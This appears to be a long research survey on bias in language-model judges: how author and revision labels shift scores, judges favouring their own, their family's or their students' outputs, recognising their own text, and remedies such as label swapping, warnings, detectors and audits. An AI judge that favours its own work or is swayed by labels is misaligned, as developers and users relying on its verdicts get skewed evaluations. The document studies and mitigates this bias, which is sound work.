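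Labels don't always shift ratings in the same direction. *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that readers couldn't reliably tell which research abstracts a model had written, but their beliefs about who wrote them strongly affected their ratings of trust and quality. Disclosing the author raised trust even when a model had written the whole abstract.

These experiments are closer to the judge's situation than the paired comparison is. They show that people use labels, but not that people are right to do so, since people and judges could share the same bias. To find out whether either group gives labels too much weight, an experimenter would need to show each reader one version and compare the ratings with an independent measure of quality.

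### How much does revision improve an answer?

A refinement label is useful evidence only if revised answers tend to be better. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, tested this with 50 questions about companies. For each question, they took the answer that finance professionals had voted the best of three and asked a language model to revise it in two ways. One revision followed the professionals' written criticisms, while the other used only their votes. Another 100 professionals then rated the three versions from 1 to 10 without knowing which was which.

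The originals averaged 6.87, the revisions based on criticisms 7.33, and those based on votes 7.29. Both gains were statistically significant but small compared with the ratings' standard deviation of about 2. If the ratings follow normal curves, a random rating of a criticism-based revision will be higher than a random rating of an original only about 57% of the time. The original had the highest average on 18 of the 50 questions, close to the one in three expected if the three versions were equally good.

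Weak answers gained the most, up to 4 points, while originals rated 9 or 10 fell by an average of 2.2. Ling and colleagues attribute the falls to unnecessary restructuring. Some of the drop is probably regression to the mean, since an answer that gets an unusually high rating partly by luck will usually get a lower one next time. If the revised versions of those top-rated answers had received the overall average of about 7.3, their ratings would have fallen by roughly the same 2.2 points.

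Models revise less well without outside feedback. In *RefineBench* (2025), which scores answers against checklists, repeated self-revision left most models' results unchanged or up to 2.5% lower, though proprietary reasoning models gained up to 2.6%. When the models were told what to fix, most improved substantially, and some became nearly perfect within five rounds. In *FinLFQA* (2025), every model tested gave worse financial answers after revising with only its own feedback. Feedback from Llama 3.3 70B helped a model with 3 billion parameters but not one with 1 billion. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may revise better.

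The gains Ling and colleagues measured give a rough limit on how much a claim of revision should raise a score. Even if the claim were always true and the judge couldn't read the text, it should add no more than the average improvement, about 0.45 points. If the judge could read the text and gave the label a weight of 0.2, as in the first example, the claim should add about 0.09 points. Xu and colleagues found a gain of 0.77 points for Llama. At a weight of 0.2, that would be justified only if revision improved answers by an average of 3.9 points.

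The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different texts and raters. Ling and colleagues also started with answers that professionals had already chosen as best, which left less room for improvement. Even the lower estimate of Llama's gain from the steering test, 0.38 points, is about four times the 0.09 that the example supports. When a model revises its own answer without help, *RefineBench* and *FinLFQA* suggest that the bonus should be close to zero.

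## Does hiding the labels remove the effect?

Hiding the labels removes the label effect, because a label that isn't in the prompt can't change the score. The text effect remains, so a judge may still favour one author's responses for their wording, opinions or quality. Some responses also reveal who wrote them.

Without labels, Saraf and colleagues found that ChatGPT chose its own posts 50% of the time and Claude 46.7%, where an even split among three authors would give 33%. They also report 45.3% for Gemini, but as explained earlier, Gemini's real share was probably 12%. The table uses 12% and fills in the remaining shares so that each judge's votes add up to 100%.

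| Judge | ChatGPT's posts | Claude's posts | Gemini's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 43.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude | 43.3 | 46.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemini | 45.3 | 42.7 | 12.0 |

ChatGPT gave 50% of its votes to its own posts, but this is weak evidence of favouritism because the other two judges also gave those posts well over a third of their votes. All three judges, including Gemini, ranked Gemini's posts last. Each judge gave its own posts a larger share of votes than the other two did on average, by about 6 points for ChatGPT, 4 for Claude and 3.5 for Gemini.

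If all three judges applied the same standard, their shares for their own posts would add up to 100%. They add up to 109% (or 142% with the published figure for Gemini). With only ten titles, the 9-point excess could easily be chance. Even a real excess wouldn't show whether ChatGPT overrated its own posts or the other two underrated them, because nobody measured the posts' quality independently.

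### Same text, different judges

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) make this comparison properly in *Who Judges Matters*. They used open models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each family judged responses from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in all. No model judged its own responses, so the experiment measures a preference for other models in the judge's family.

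Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge family $j$ gives candidate family $c$, where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a verdict that reverses with the order as 0.5. Every judge hands out the same total support, so

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

where $b_c$ is the candidate family's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is any extra support from this particular judge. The strengths sum to zero over the four families, and so do the extras along every row and column. Comparing a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its average support for the other three gives $\frac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which mixes quality with favouritism. Keeping the candidate family fixed and comparing its own judge with the other three judges gives $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, and the quality term drops out.

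| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Corrected preference, in points | Uncorrected preference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi have the same corrected preference. The uncorrected figures make Qwen look heavily biased and Yi impartial because Qwen wrote the strongest responses and Yi the weakest.

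The average preference of 6.7 points is very unlikely to be chance. It also remained in a check against human verdicts on 248 of the pairs, so a difference in quality that people could see doesn't explain it. But the judges were weak, reversing 55% of their verdicts when the order of the responses changed and matching the human verdict only 57% of the time, so the figure may not predict how better judges would behave. It may also be too low for this panel, because counting reversed verdicts as ties hides any preference on those pairs.

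### Can judges recognise their own writing?

A judge might favour its own text because it recognises the text as its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B, all long out of date. The models summarised news articles from two collections. The researchers removed bullet points and opening lines such as "Here are some highlights", then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person and asked which it had written.

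GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their accuracy above 90%. Across the trained and untrained versions, the models that recognised their own summaries best also preferred them most.

Panickssery and colleagues offer this as initial evidence that recognition causes preference, but there are at least two other explanations. A model that can't recognize its own summary may just name the one it prefers, so its answers about authorship will match its preferences. Also, both questions showed two summaries and asked for "1" or "2", so a model trained to give the number of its own summary may have kept doing so out of habit when asked which was better.

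Later work is divided on whether models recognise their own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one study with mixed results and another, by Davidson and colleagues, that found no consistent recognition. In the Davidson study, models picked the answer they judged best, regardless of who had written it. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models did little better than chance when asked which of ten models had written a text. When asked whether a text was their own, most of them rarely answered yes.

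GPT-4 was just as unlikely to claim authorship in the 2024 experiment when it saw one summary at a time. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the task, since comparing two texts is easier than identifying one. In a blind evaluation, a judge is probably less able to identify its own work when it scores texts directly than when it compares them in pairs.

### Preference for familiar text

A judge could also favour its own writing without recognising it, if it favours any text that it finds easy to predict. The usual measure is *perplexity*. For a text of $T$ tokens,

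$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the actual next token a probability of about one half on average. A model's own output usually has low perplexity because the model chose those tokens for being probable.

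Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' responses. They measured how much more often a judge agreed with the human vote when the vote favoured the judge's own response. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own responses and 42.5% of the votes against them, a difference of 52 percentage points.

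The 0.52 doesn't show how much of GPT-4's preference was bias, because a perfect judge could do worse on this measure. Suppose GPT-4's response is better in 95% of pairs and people vote for the wrong response 10% of the time. People then vote against GPT-4 in 14% of pairs, and about two thirds of those votes are mistakes. A judge that always picks the better response would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and only 32% of the votes against it, a difference of 0.67. The actual votes went against GPT-4 in 12% of cases, so these invented numbers are plausible.

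In the perplexity analysis by Wataoka and colleagues, most of the open judges chose low-perplexity responses more often than people did, and for most of them it made little difference whether they had written the response themselves. The researchers conclude that judges prefer their own responses mainly because the text is familiar to them. They couldn't test this on GPT-4, the judge with the largest difference, because they had no access to its perplexity values.

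Newer evidence partly supports them. Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each response. The typical token probability was about 50% for text from the judge's own family and 25% for text from other families. Adjusting for this reduced the measured family preference by 61%, though a statistically significant part remained. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, since related models could share both a writing style and standards for a good answer.

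*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that five instruction-tuned models all predicted the next token with lower entropy, meaning more confidently, when reading their own responses than when reading another model's. The gap was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) at around 70 billion. If familiarity does drive self-preference, the effect may be stronger in larger judges, though the models in this experiment were only reading responses, not judging them.

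### Models trained on the judge's outputs

Developers often train a smaller "student" model on responses written by a larger one. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours students trained on its own responses. They trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each on 30,000 responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Those three models then judged the students against one another.

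Their *preference leakage score* is the difference between the win rate a judge gives its own student and the student's average win rate from the two judges, divided by that average. If one judge gives its student 64% and the other gives that student 36%, the average is 50% and the score is $(64-50)/50 = 28\%$. The published score is the mean for the two students. The following results are averages over two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

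| Pair of judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large in every comparison that involves Gemini but close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so it doesn't hold for all judges and their students. It also weakened when the judge was less closely related to the student's teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when closely related models did the judging instead, and to 2.8% with older models from the same companies.

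The judges favoured their own students' responses but couldn't recognise them. When asked whether a response came from their own student, they were right 41% to 53% of the time with single responses and 30% to 52% with pairs, no better than guessing. A small text classifier (BERT) identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the responses did contain clues to their origin.

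It is hard to check that an evaluation is blind. Asking the judge to guess the author isn't enough, because the judge may favour the text even when it fails to name the author. A separate classifier gives a better idea of what the text reveals about its author, but it doesn't show whether the judge uses that information.

### How much of the preference is deserved?

Judges that prefer their own answers may be right to do so. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the answers could be checked. Eleven judges each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models.

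In pairs with exactly one correct answer, when Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own mathematics answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the factual questions. The two mathematics figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. For example, a judge whose own answer was correct in 96 of every 100 such pairs would wrongly choose its own answer only three or four times. Its preference for its own answers would usually be correct, but it would miss most of its own errors.

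This second tendency, which Chen and colleagues call harmful self-preference, is harmful but need not come from a model favoring its own work. A model that misunderstood a problem when answering it will probably misunderstand it again when judging, and would then accept the same mistake in anyone's answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took cases where the judge's own response $o_J$ was worse than a reference response $o_R$ and replaced it with another model's response $o_K$ that was also worse than the reference. With $s_J$ standing for the probability that the judge votes for the first response listed, the excess preference for its own work is

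$$\Delta s_J = s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R).$$

Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in the usual way remained, but this average combines very different results. On factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points more than other models' wrong answers, while Llama 3.2 3B favoured its own by 13 points less. Qwen2.5 72B favoured its own by 20 points more in mathematics and 19 points more on factual questions, but it got so few questions wrong that these figures are based on 20 and 50 items respectively.

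The control also undermines the older work on news summaries. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced that experiment on the CNN/DailyMail articles, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summary 49% of the time, which earlier methods would count as a strong bias, but it voted for other models' inferior summaries 67% of the time. This result rests on 59 summaries that GPT-5 had judged to be worse, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 was biased against its own work, but it does not support the idea that GPT-4 favoured it.

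Subtracting the other models' results may remove too much. The judge may also favour a replacement response that comes from its own family or resembles its own writing, and the subtraction then cancels part of a real bias towards familiar text. Roytburg and colleagues measured only the favour a judge reserves for its own responses, but a benchmark that uses a Qwen judge could also be biased towards any other model that writes like Qwen.

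### Disguising the author

If judges respond to style, rewriting the responses might hide the author better than deleting names. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each judge saw its own answer and another model's, each with a short explanation, and had to pick the correct one. A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms.

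The table gives results for four of the nine judges. Correct verdicts refer to cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right.

| Judge | Correct verdicts, before and after | Recognised its own answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
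| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

Replacing two words with synonyms made these judges 3 to 7 points more accurate on their own mistakes. Thirty human annotators saw no difference in quality across 500 examples, which suggests that the gain did not come from the synonyms making the explanations worse. The judges also reacted less to the same edits when they were comparing two other models' answers.

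Mahbub and Feng think that the synonyms worked by making the judge's answer harder to recognise. Their figures don't fit that very well, because recognition fell by only 1 to 3 points, and Mistral, which gained the most accuracy, had almost the smallest fall. Mistral also preferred its own wrong answers nearly three quarters of the time while recognising its own answers only 8% of the time, though the low figure may come from how they counted replies that changed with the order of the answers. In a smaller test on programming, restyling the code raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 23% to 55%, while recognition stayed at 14%. That comparison had only about 22 problems, but a loss of familiarity seems at least as good an explanation as a loss of recognition.

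The edits raised overall accuracy for six of the nine judges, by up to 5.4 points, but lowered it for three. Overall accuracy includes cases where the judge's own answer was right. The largest drop was 2.8 points, for DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek became more accurate when its own answer was wrong, so the loss must have come from cases where its own answer was right. Those were the majority, since its answers beat its rivals' 66% of the time.

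Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected this to remove self-preference. Instead, judges recognised their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng argue that when the styles match, the judge falls back on which answer it agrees with, and it agrees with its own. Rewriting can't hide that without changing what the answer says. Some paraphrases may also have damaged the rival's explanation, since the human check they describe in detail covered the synonyms, not the paraphrases.

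Style still affected the judges' choices when it conflicted with their opinions. When Mahbub and Feng paired the rival's correct option with an explanation written by the judge, the three larger judges among their original five became more likely to choose that option over the one they had selected earlier.

The results for students of the judge, meaning models trained on its outputs, are mixed too. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite responses to remove one kind of clue at a time. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when style was removed, 9.8% when formatting was removed and 11.2% when wording was removed. For the Llama and Gemini students, the same changes lowered it from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2% respectively. But in a separate test against human verdicts, paraphrasing slightly raised GPT-4's bias towards its students, from 17.8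 to 18.7 on their measure.

Rewriting responses can reduce a judge's preference, but not reliably, and the benchmark then no longer tests quite what the models wrote. This matters for tasks such as fiction or summarising, where style is part of the quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that self-preference is affected by both response style and the data used in the judge's later training. An evaluator can't change that data by editing a response.

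### When blinding widens a gap

Hiding labels can widen the gap between two authors' scores. In the health study by Sun and colleagues, people trusted answers more when they were labeled "human", but under the same label they trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals'. With true labels, the "human" label offset part of GPT-4o's advantage, and its answers averaged 3.78 against the professionals' 3.67.

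Averaging over both labels gives GPT-4o 3.85 and the professionals 3.62, a lead of 0.23. More generally, if $T$ is the average text effect in favour of AI answers and $L$ is the average label effect in favour of the human label, then

$$\text{lead with true labels} = T - L, \qquad \text{lead averaged over labels} = T.$$

Here $T$ is about 0.23 and $L$ about 0.12. Removing the label effect doubles GPT-4o's lead.

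Whether the wider gap is more accurate depends on how much trust the answers deserved. If GPT-4o's answers deserved a lead of 0.23, the true labels removed half of it. If the two sets of answers were equally trustworthy and readers were misled by fluent writing, the label bias cancelled half of that error, and blinding restores it. The blind result is closer to the truth whenever the deserved lead is above 0.17, the midpoint between the labelled and blind leads. Sun and colleagues had experts check that the answers were comparable in length, format and relevance, but they didn't measure how much trust each answer deserved.

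The eight language-model judges showed both effects in the same directions, so hiding the labels would widen GPT-4o's lead in their scores too, though by an unknown amount.

The average over labels also only approximates a blind test. Sun and colleagues had no unlabelled condition, and readers who see no label may still guess the author. If they assumed that every answer was human work, the lead would be 0.25 (3.92 against 3.67). If they assumed that every answer came from an AI, it would be 0.22. If they could tell from the text who wrote each answer and reacted to their guesses as they did to the labels, the lead would be 0.11, the same as with the labels shown. The judges' ratings with the meaningless "TAG" label were closer to those with the human label, so something near the first case is most likely for them.

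Blinding can also narrow a gap. In the blog-post experiment, true labels raised Claude's votes for its own posts and cut its votes for Gemini's from 10% to zero, so removing the labels brought the two vote shares closer together. An evaluator can't tell which effect blinding will have without running the test both with and without labels.

### Clues inside the response

Deleting an author field or a file name doesn't remove labels within the response itself. A response may name the model that wrote it or the model's developer, and a code sample may have a comment saying what generated it. Wataoka and colleagues print a GPT-4 response to a request for a list of blue items that opens "As a language model AI, I can't see the physical objects around you." GPT-4 preferred that response to GPT-3.5 Turbo's plain list, while the human voter preferred the list. One example can't show that the opening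 influenced GPT-4, but it would have let any judge that penalises AI work identify the response as AI-written.

An evaluator can't always delete a sentence that reveals the author without changing what is being judged. The disclaimer about not seeing the objects, for example, might reasonably lead a reader to score the response higher for honesty or lower for fussiness. Replacing a model's name with a neutral phrase changes the response less, but a phrase such as "as an AI model" has no neutral equivalent.

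Revision can leave similar traces in a response, such as an opening "Revised answer:", a closing list of changes, or a phrase like "I have now corrected the date" anywhere in the text. None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of these natural traces. In the closest test, a sentence in the response claiming careful revision raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores. Deleting only the metadata would have left that sentence in place. The sentence was also a much stronger recommendation than a bare heading, so a heading may have a smaller effect.

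If a model writes a draft, revises it and then judges the result in the same conversation, the earlier turns show who wrote the text and what it looked like before, even without labels. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models, and that the shifts were largest when the evaluating model really was the author. Earlier drafts have a less predictable effect, since the revision history raised some judges' scores and lowered others' in the 2024 experiment.

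Giving the judge only the request and the final response in a new conversation removes those earlier turns. Any change note at the end of the response remains and has to be removed separately. For some requests, it can't be removed. For example, if a user asks for an edited paragraph and an explanation of the edits, the change note is part of the requested answer.

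## What helps when a label cannot be hidden?

The best-supported remedy is to judge under both labellings and average the results. Researchers have tested few of the alternatives on provenance labels and almost none on refinement labels. Most of the evidence for these alternatives comes from studies of other biases, such as a preference for answers that cite authorities.

Some tasks require the label. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), judges check whether the sources retrieved by a research agent support the claims in its report, so they have to see the sources. A judge that checks whether a revision dealt with a reviewer's criticisms has to know which version came first.

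When a label cannot be hidden completely, the evaluator can often still remove part of the information. The citation checker needs the cited documents but not the name of the model that wrote the report. If a judge only has to say which version is better, the evaluator can show the draft and the revision in random order as responses 1 and 2. The evaluator can also ask a narrower question. *Cited but Not Verified* scores specific factual criteria instead of overall quality as a precaution against judge bias. This is consistent with the results of Nahar and colleagues, who found almost no label effect when judges rated only the logic of a comment.

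### Telling the judge to ignore the label

Ye and colleagues recommend telling the judge to ignore the identity of whoever it is assessing. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, suggest similar wording. Neither paper compares judges with and without the instruction, and there seems to be no direct test of it on provenance or refinement labels. Ye and colleagues' own prompts warned the judge against favouring names, but revealed names still changed some verdicts.

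In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested warnings against seven other biases, of which authority bias is the closest to a provenance label. To test for it, they added invented citations and institutional references only to the wrong answer in each of 500 pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning beforehand | Self-critique afterwards | Separate detector |
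|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

The warning named the bias before the judge saw the answers. In self-critique, the judge gave a verdict, then checked it for signs of the bias and decided again. Of the 106 pairs Claude got wrong under the standard prompt, the warning corrected 62 and self-critique only 28. In its critiques, Claude typically recognised that a citation was fake and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased.

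These gains may not carry over to provenance labels, because the citations always accompanied the wrong answer. A judge that distrusted all citations would do as well on this test as one that ignored them. If a warning made the judge distrust labels in the same way, the judge might mark down genuine expert work. To detect this, an experimenter would have to put the "expert" label on the better response half the time.

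A claim that most people prefer one answer resembles a label more closely in form, because it leaves the answers unchanged. The warning raised accuracy by 0.6 to 5.6 points when judges saw such a claim. Over all 21 combinations of judge and bias, it improved 13 results and worsened 7, with no decline larger than 1.8 points. Adding the warning takes little effort, so it is worth trying, provided the evaluator checks the result.

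In one of their controls, Yin and colleagues tested provenance labels by telling Claude that the verdict under review was either its own or another model's. Accuracy after the review differed by at most 0.8 points for any of the seven biases. This is reassuring for self-critique, although overall accuracy can be similar even when individual verdicts changed in opposite directions.

### Averaging over swapped labels

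Suppose two responses deserve scores of 7.0 and 6.8, and the label "human" adds 0.4 points to either of them while "AI" adds nothing.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Lead of response 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Response 1 "human", response 2 "AI" | 7.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Response 1 "AI", response 2 "human" | 7.0 | 7.2 | −0.2 |
| Average of the two labellings | 7.2 | 7.0 | 0.2 |

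Averaging recovers the correct lead because each response gets the bonus once. Both averages are still 0.2 points too high, which doesn't affect the ranking but could lift a response over a fixed pass mark.

Now suppose the "human" label adds 0.4 points to response 1 but 1.0 to response 2. The averages become 7.2 and 7.3, so the weaker response scores higher. If the label adds $L_1$ to response 1 and $L_2$ to response 2, averaging leaves an error of $(L_1 - L_2)/2$ in response 1's lead, which is −0.3 here.

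Popov's results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 suggest that this error can be large. Labelling a document with the model's own name rather than a rival's changed the score by between −0.56 and +0.75 points, depending on the document. If the rival names had no effect of their own, averaging would leave an error of about 0.65 points in a comparison of the two documents at the extremes.

Haverals and Martin's results allow a rough check of averaging, which they didn't set out to test. In their first study, the AI version's share of the judges' choices was 47.0% when averaged over true and reversed labels, and 49.4% without labels. In the second study, the shares were 52.8% and 54.5%. With true labels alone, the shares differed from the unlabeled ones by 19.6 and 14.6 points. Averaging therefore removed most of the error in the overall shares, though it may not have corrected every individual verdict.

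The method doubles the number of calls, and reversing the order of the responses doubles it again. With $k$ labels, the evaluator needs $k$ labellings to put every label on every response. In pairwise comparison, the result is a tie if the judge changes its choice when the labels change. This happened in about a third of cases in Haverals and Martin's second study. An evaluator who needs a winner must send those pairs to a person or use another tie-break.

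Swapping also requires false labels, which the judge may be able to detect. For example, if the later version ends with a list of corrections, the label "first draft" contradicts the text.

### Neutral placeholders

A placeholder replaces the author's name with a code, such as "Source K7". Sun and colleagues used one, "TAG", as an experimental control. Codes let a judge track which document supports which claim without learning who published each document. They are no use when the judge has to assess the publisher's reliability.

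The word "unknown" is a poor placeholder because it still indicates that the author is missing or withheld. Both judges tested by Marioriyad and colleagues slightly preferred "LLM" to "unknown", though the differences could be due to chance. A meaningless code may not be neutral either, since judges treated "TAG" much like a human label. Evaluators should therefore compare the placeholder with a blind condition wherever the task allows one.

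### Searching the prompt for bias

Ye and colleagues also tested whether a model could find the source of a bias in a judging prompt before anyone used the prompt. They gave the model the prompt and definitions of eight biases, then asked which were present. When the prompt revealed model names, GPT-4 Turbo identified this bias 48% of the time, reported no bias 34% of the time, and presumably named some other bias the remaining 18% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified it 96% of the time.

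Refinement labels were not among the eight biases. The task was also easy for model names, since the definition included an instruction to look for a name in the prompt. A script with a list of model names could do much of this task.

Ye and colleagues report no results for prompts without a bias, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Claude correctly never answered "no bias" for prompts with any of the eight types of bias, but a model that reported a bias in every prompt would do the same. Asking a model to check prompts for bias could still catch labels left in by accident, such as the record of an earlier revision round. If the label has to stay, finding it doesn't reduce its effect.

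### A separate detector for biased verdicts

A second model, called a detector, can check the judge's verdict for bias. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to do this. The detector reads the request, the responses and the verdict, then writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict is biased. If it is, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. This repeats, up to a set limit, until the detector finds no bias.

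In the detector's training data, a verdict counted as biased if the judge was right on the original item and wrong after one of four biases was added: length, position, majority opinion or emotional tone. Across eight judges, the detector with 8 billion parameters raised accuracy by an average of 18.5% and consistency by 10.9%. Neither the training nor the tests involved provenance or refinement labels.

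Yang and colleagues report that the detector generalises well to other biases, but Yin and colleagues found mixed results with newer judges. The detector helped all three judges with authority bias, though less than a simple warning did. On two other unfamiliar biases, confident wording and neat formatting, it lowered accuracy in five of six cases. It also made all three judges less consistent when the order of the responses changed, even though it had been trained on position bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

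The detector also receives the judge's name as a hint about the judge's ability. That name is a provenance label on the verdict, so an evaluator who uses such a detector should check whether its findings change when the name changes.

### Training the judge

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark of 12 biases called JudgeBiasBench and trained judges to resist them. Two of the biases involve starting a response with a description of its author, such as "I am a woman", but none involves naming a model, a human, an expert or an AI as the author.

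The bias closest to a refinement label is called superficial reflection. The better response comes first, followed by "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" and then the worse response, so that the worse one looks like a considered revision of the better one. Of the verdicts that were correct without the phrase, between 7.1% (Qwen3 8B) and 33.7% (Qwen2.5 7B) became wrong with it. Some of those verdicts might also have changed if the judge had been rerun without the phrase.

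Researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B by first showing it examples of GPT-4o reasoning about biased comparisons, then rewarding it for choosing the better response. Across all 12 biases, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without bias examples lowered it to 20.7%, so the bias examples account for about 10 points of the 16-point drop.

The trained judge may have overcorrected. It was right on 72.1% of the original pairs but 77.4% of the pairs with an added bias. A judge that ignored the bias should score about the same on both. In the training examples, the misleading feature accompanied the worse response, so the judge could earn rewards by treating the feature as a sign of poor quality. Part of the gap may also come from filtering, because the researchers kept only the rewritten pairs in which a strong model still picked the better response.

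A judge trained in the same way on refinement labels could learn to score revised responses too low. To prevent this, the training data would need the label "revised" on better and worse responses equally often. The method also works only on judges that developers can fine-tune, which rules out many commercial models. The tests covered only biases that appeared in training, so they don't show that the resistance extends to new labels. Raising the share of bias examples in the training data also lowered accuracy on some general benchmarks.

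### Judges that reason at length

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives the most direct evidence on whether reasoning reduces the effect of provenance labels. It compared judges with and without a reasoning step on 1,000 items from RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences. One test replaced anonymous labels with the names of well-known systems. Reasoning made the judges more robust to every bias tested, including bias from these names. However, reasoning may also make verdicts more consistent across reruns, which would make a judge look more robust even if the names biased it just as much.

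Other results are less encouraging. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length are still susceptible to judging biases, according to the summary in *Cited but Not Verified*. Zhou and colleagues credit reasoning with making judges more robust, but their figures are ambiguous. Across the 12 biases, 12.3% of correct verdicts became wrong for o4-mini, a reasoning model, and 12.4% for Kimi K2 Instruct, which isn't one. With the "wait, wait, wait" phrase, the figures were 8.5% and 8.7%. General ability may explain the judges' robustness as much as reasoning does.

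Asking an ordinary model to think step by step is a weaker version of the same remedy. It made little difference to the penalties GPT-4.1 gave in Xu and colleagues' experiment on unfavourable labels.

### Several judges

Gao and colleagues recommend combining verdicts from different models but don't test it. Whether it works depends on how much of the label effect the judges share. Suppose judge $j$ has a label effect of $L + d_j$, where $L$ is common to all judges and $d_j$ varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average effect for a panel of $m$ judges then has a mean of $L$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, so adding judges makes the bias more predictable but doesn't reduce $L$. With $L = 0.4$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and nine judges, the average effect is 0.4 ± 0.07.

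Majority voting can amplify a shared bias. Suppose two responses are equally good and each judge picks the one labelled "human" 56% of the time. If the judges decide independently, a majority of nine judges will pick it 64% of the time.

A panel of judges is less useful against label effects that the judges share. All 13 judges in Haverals and Martin's first study shifted towards text labelled as human, as did all eight in the health study by Sun and colleagues. A panel is more useful against the labels "your own" and "another model's". All ten judges tested by Chae and colleagues favoured work labelled as their own, but if every judge on a panel is also a contestant, each response gets that bonus from a different judge, and the bonuses cancel if they are the same size.

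### A label-swap audit

Published results may not apply to a particular judge and task, so an evaluator should measure the label's effect directly. For pairwise comparison, the audit needs pairs from the evaluator's own workload, including some that are close in quality. The evaluator randomizes the order within each pair once and uses that order in all five conditions.

| Condition | Label on response 1 | Label on response 2 | What it measures |
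|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | None | Baseline |
| Placeholder | Random code | Random code | Effect of an added line |
| First labelling | Human | AI | Verdict with labels |
| Swapped labelling | AI | Human | Net shift and flips |
| First labelling again | Human | AI | Rerun noise |

If the judge can't do the task without labels, the placeholder condition becomes the baseline. The human-written text should come first in half the pairs, so that each label appears equally often on each kind of text.

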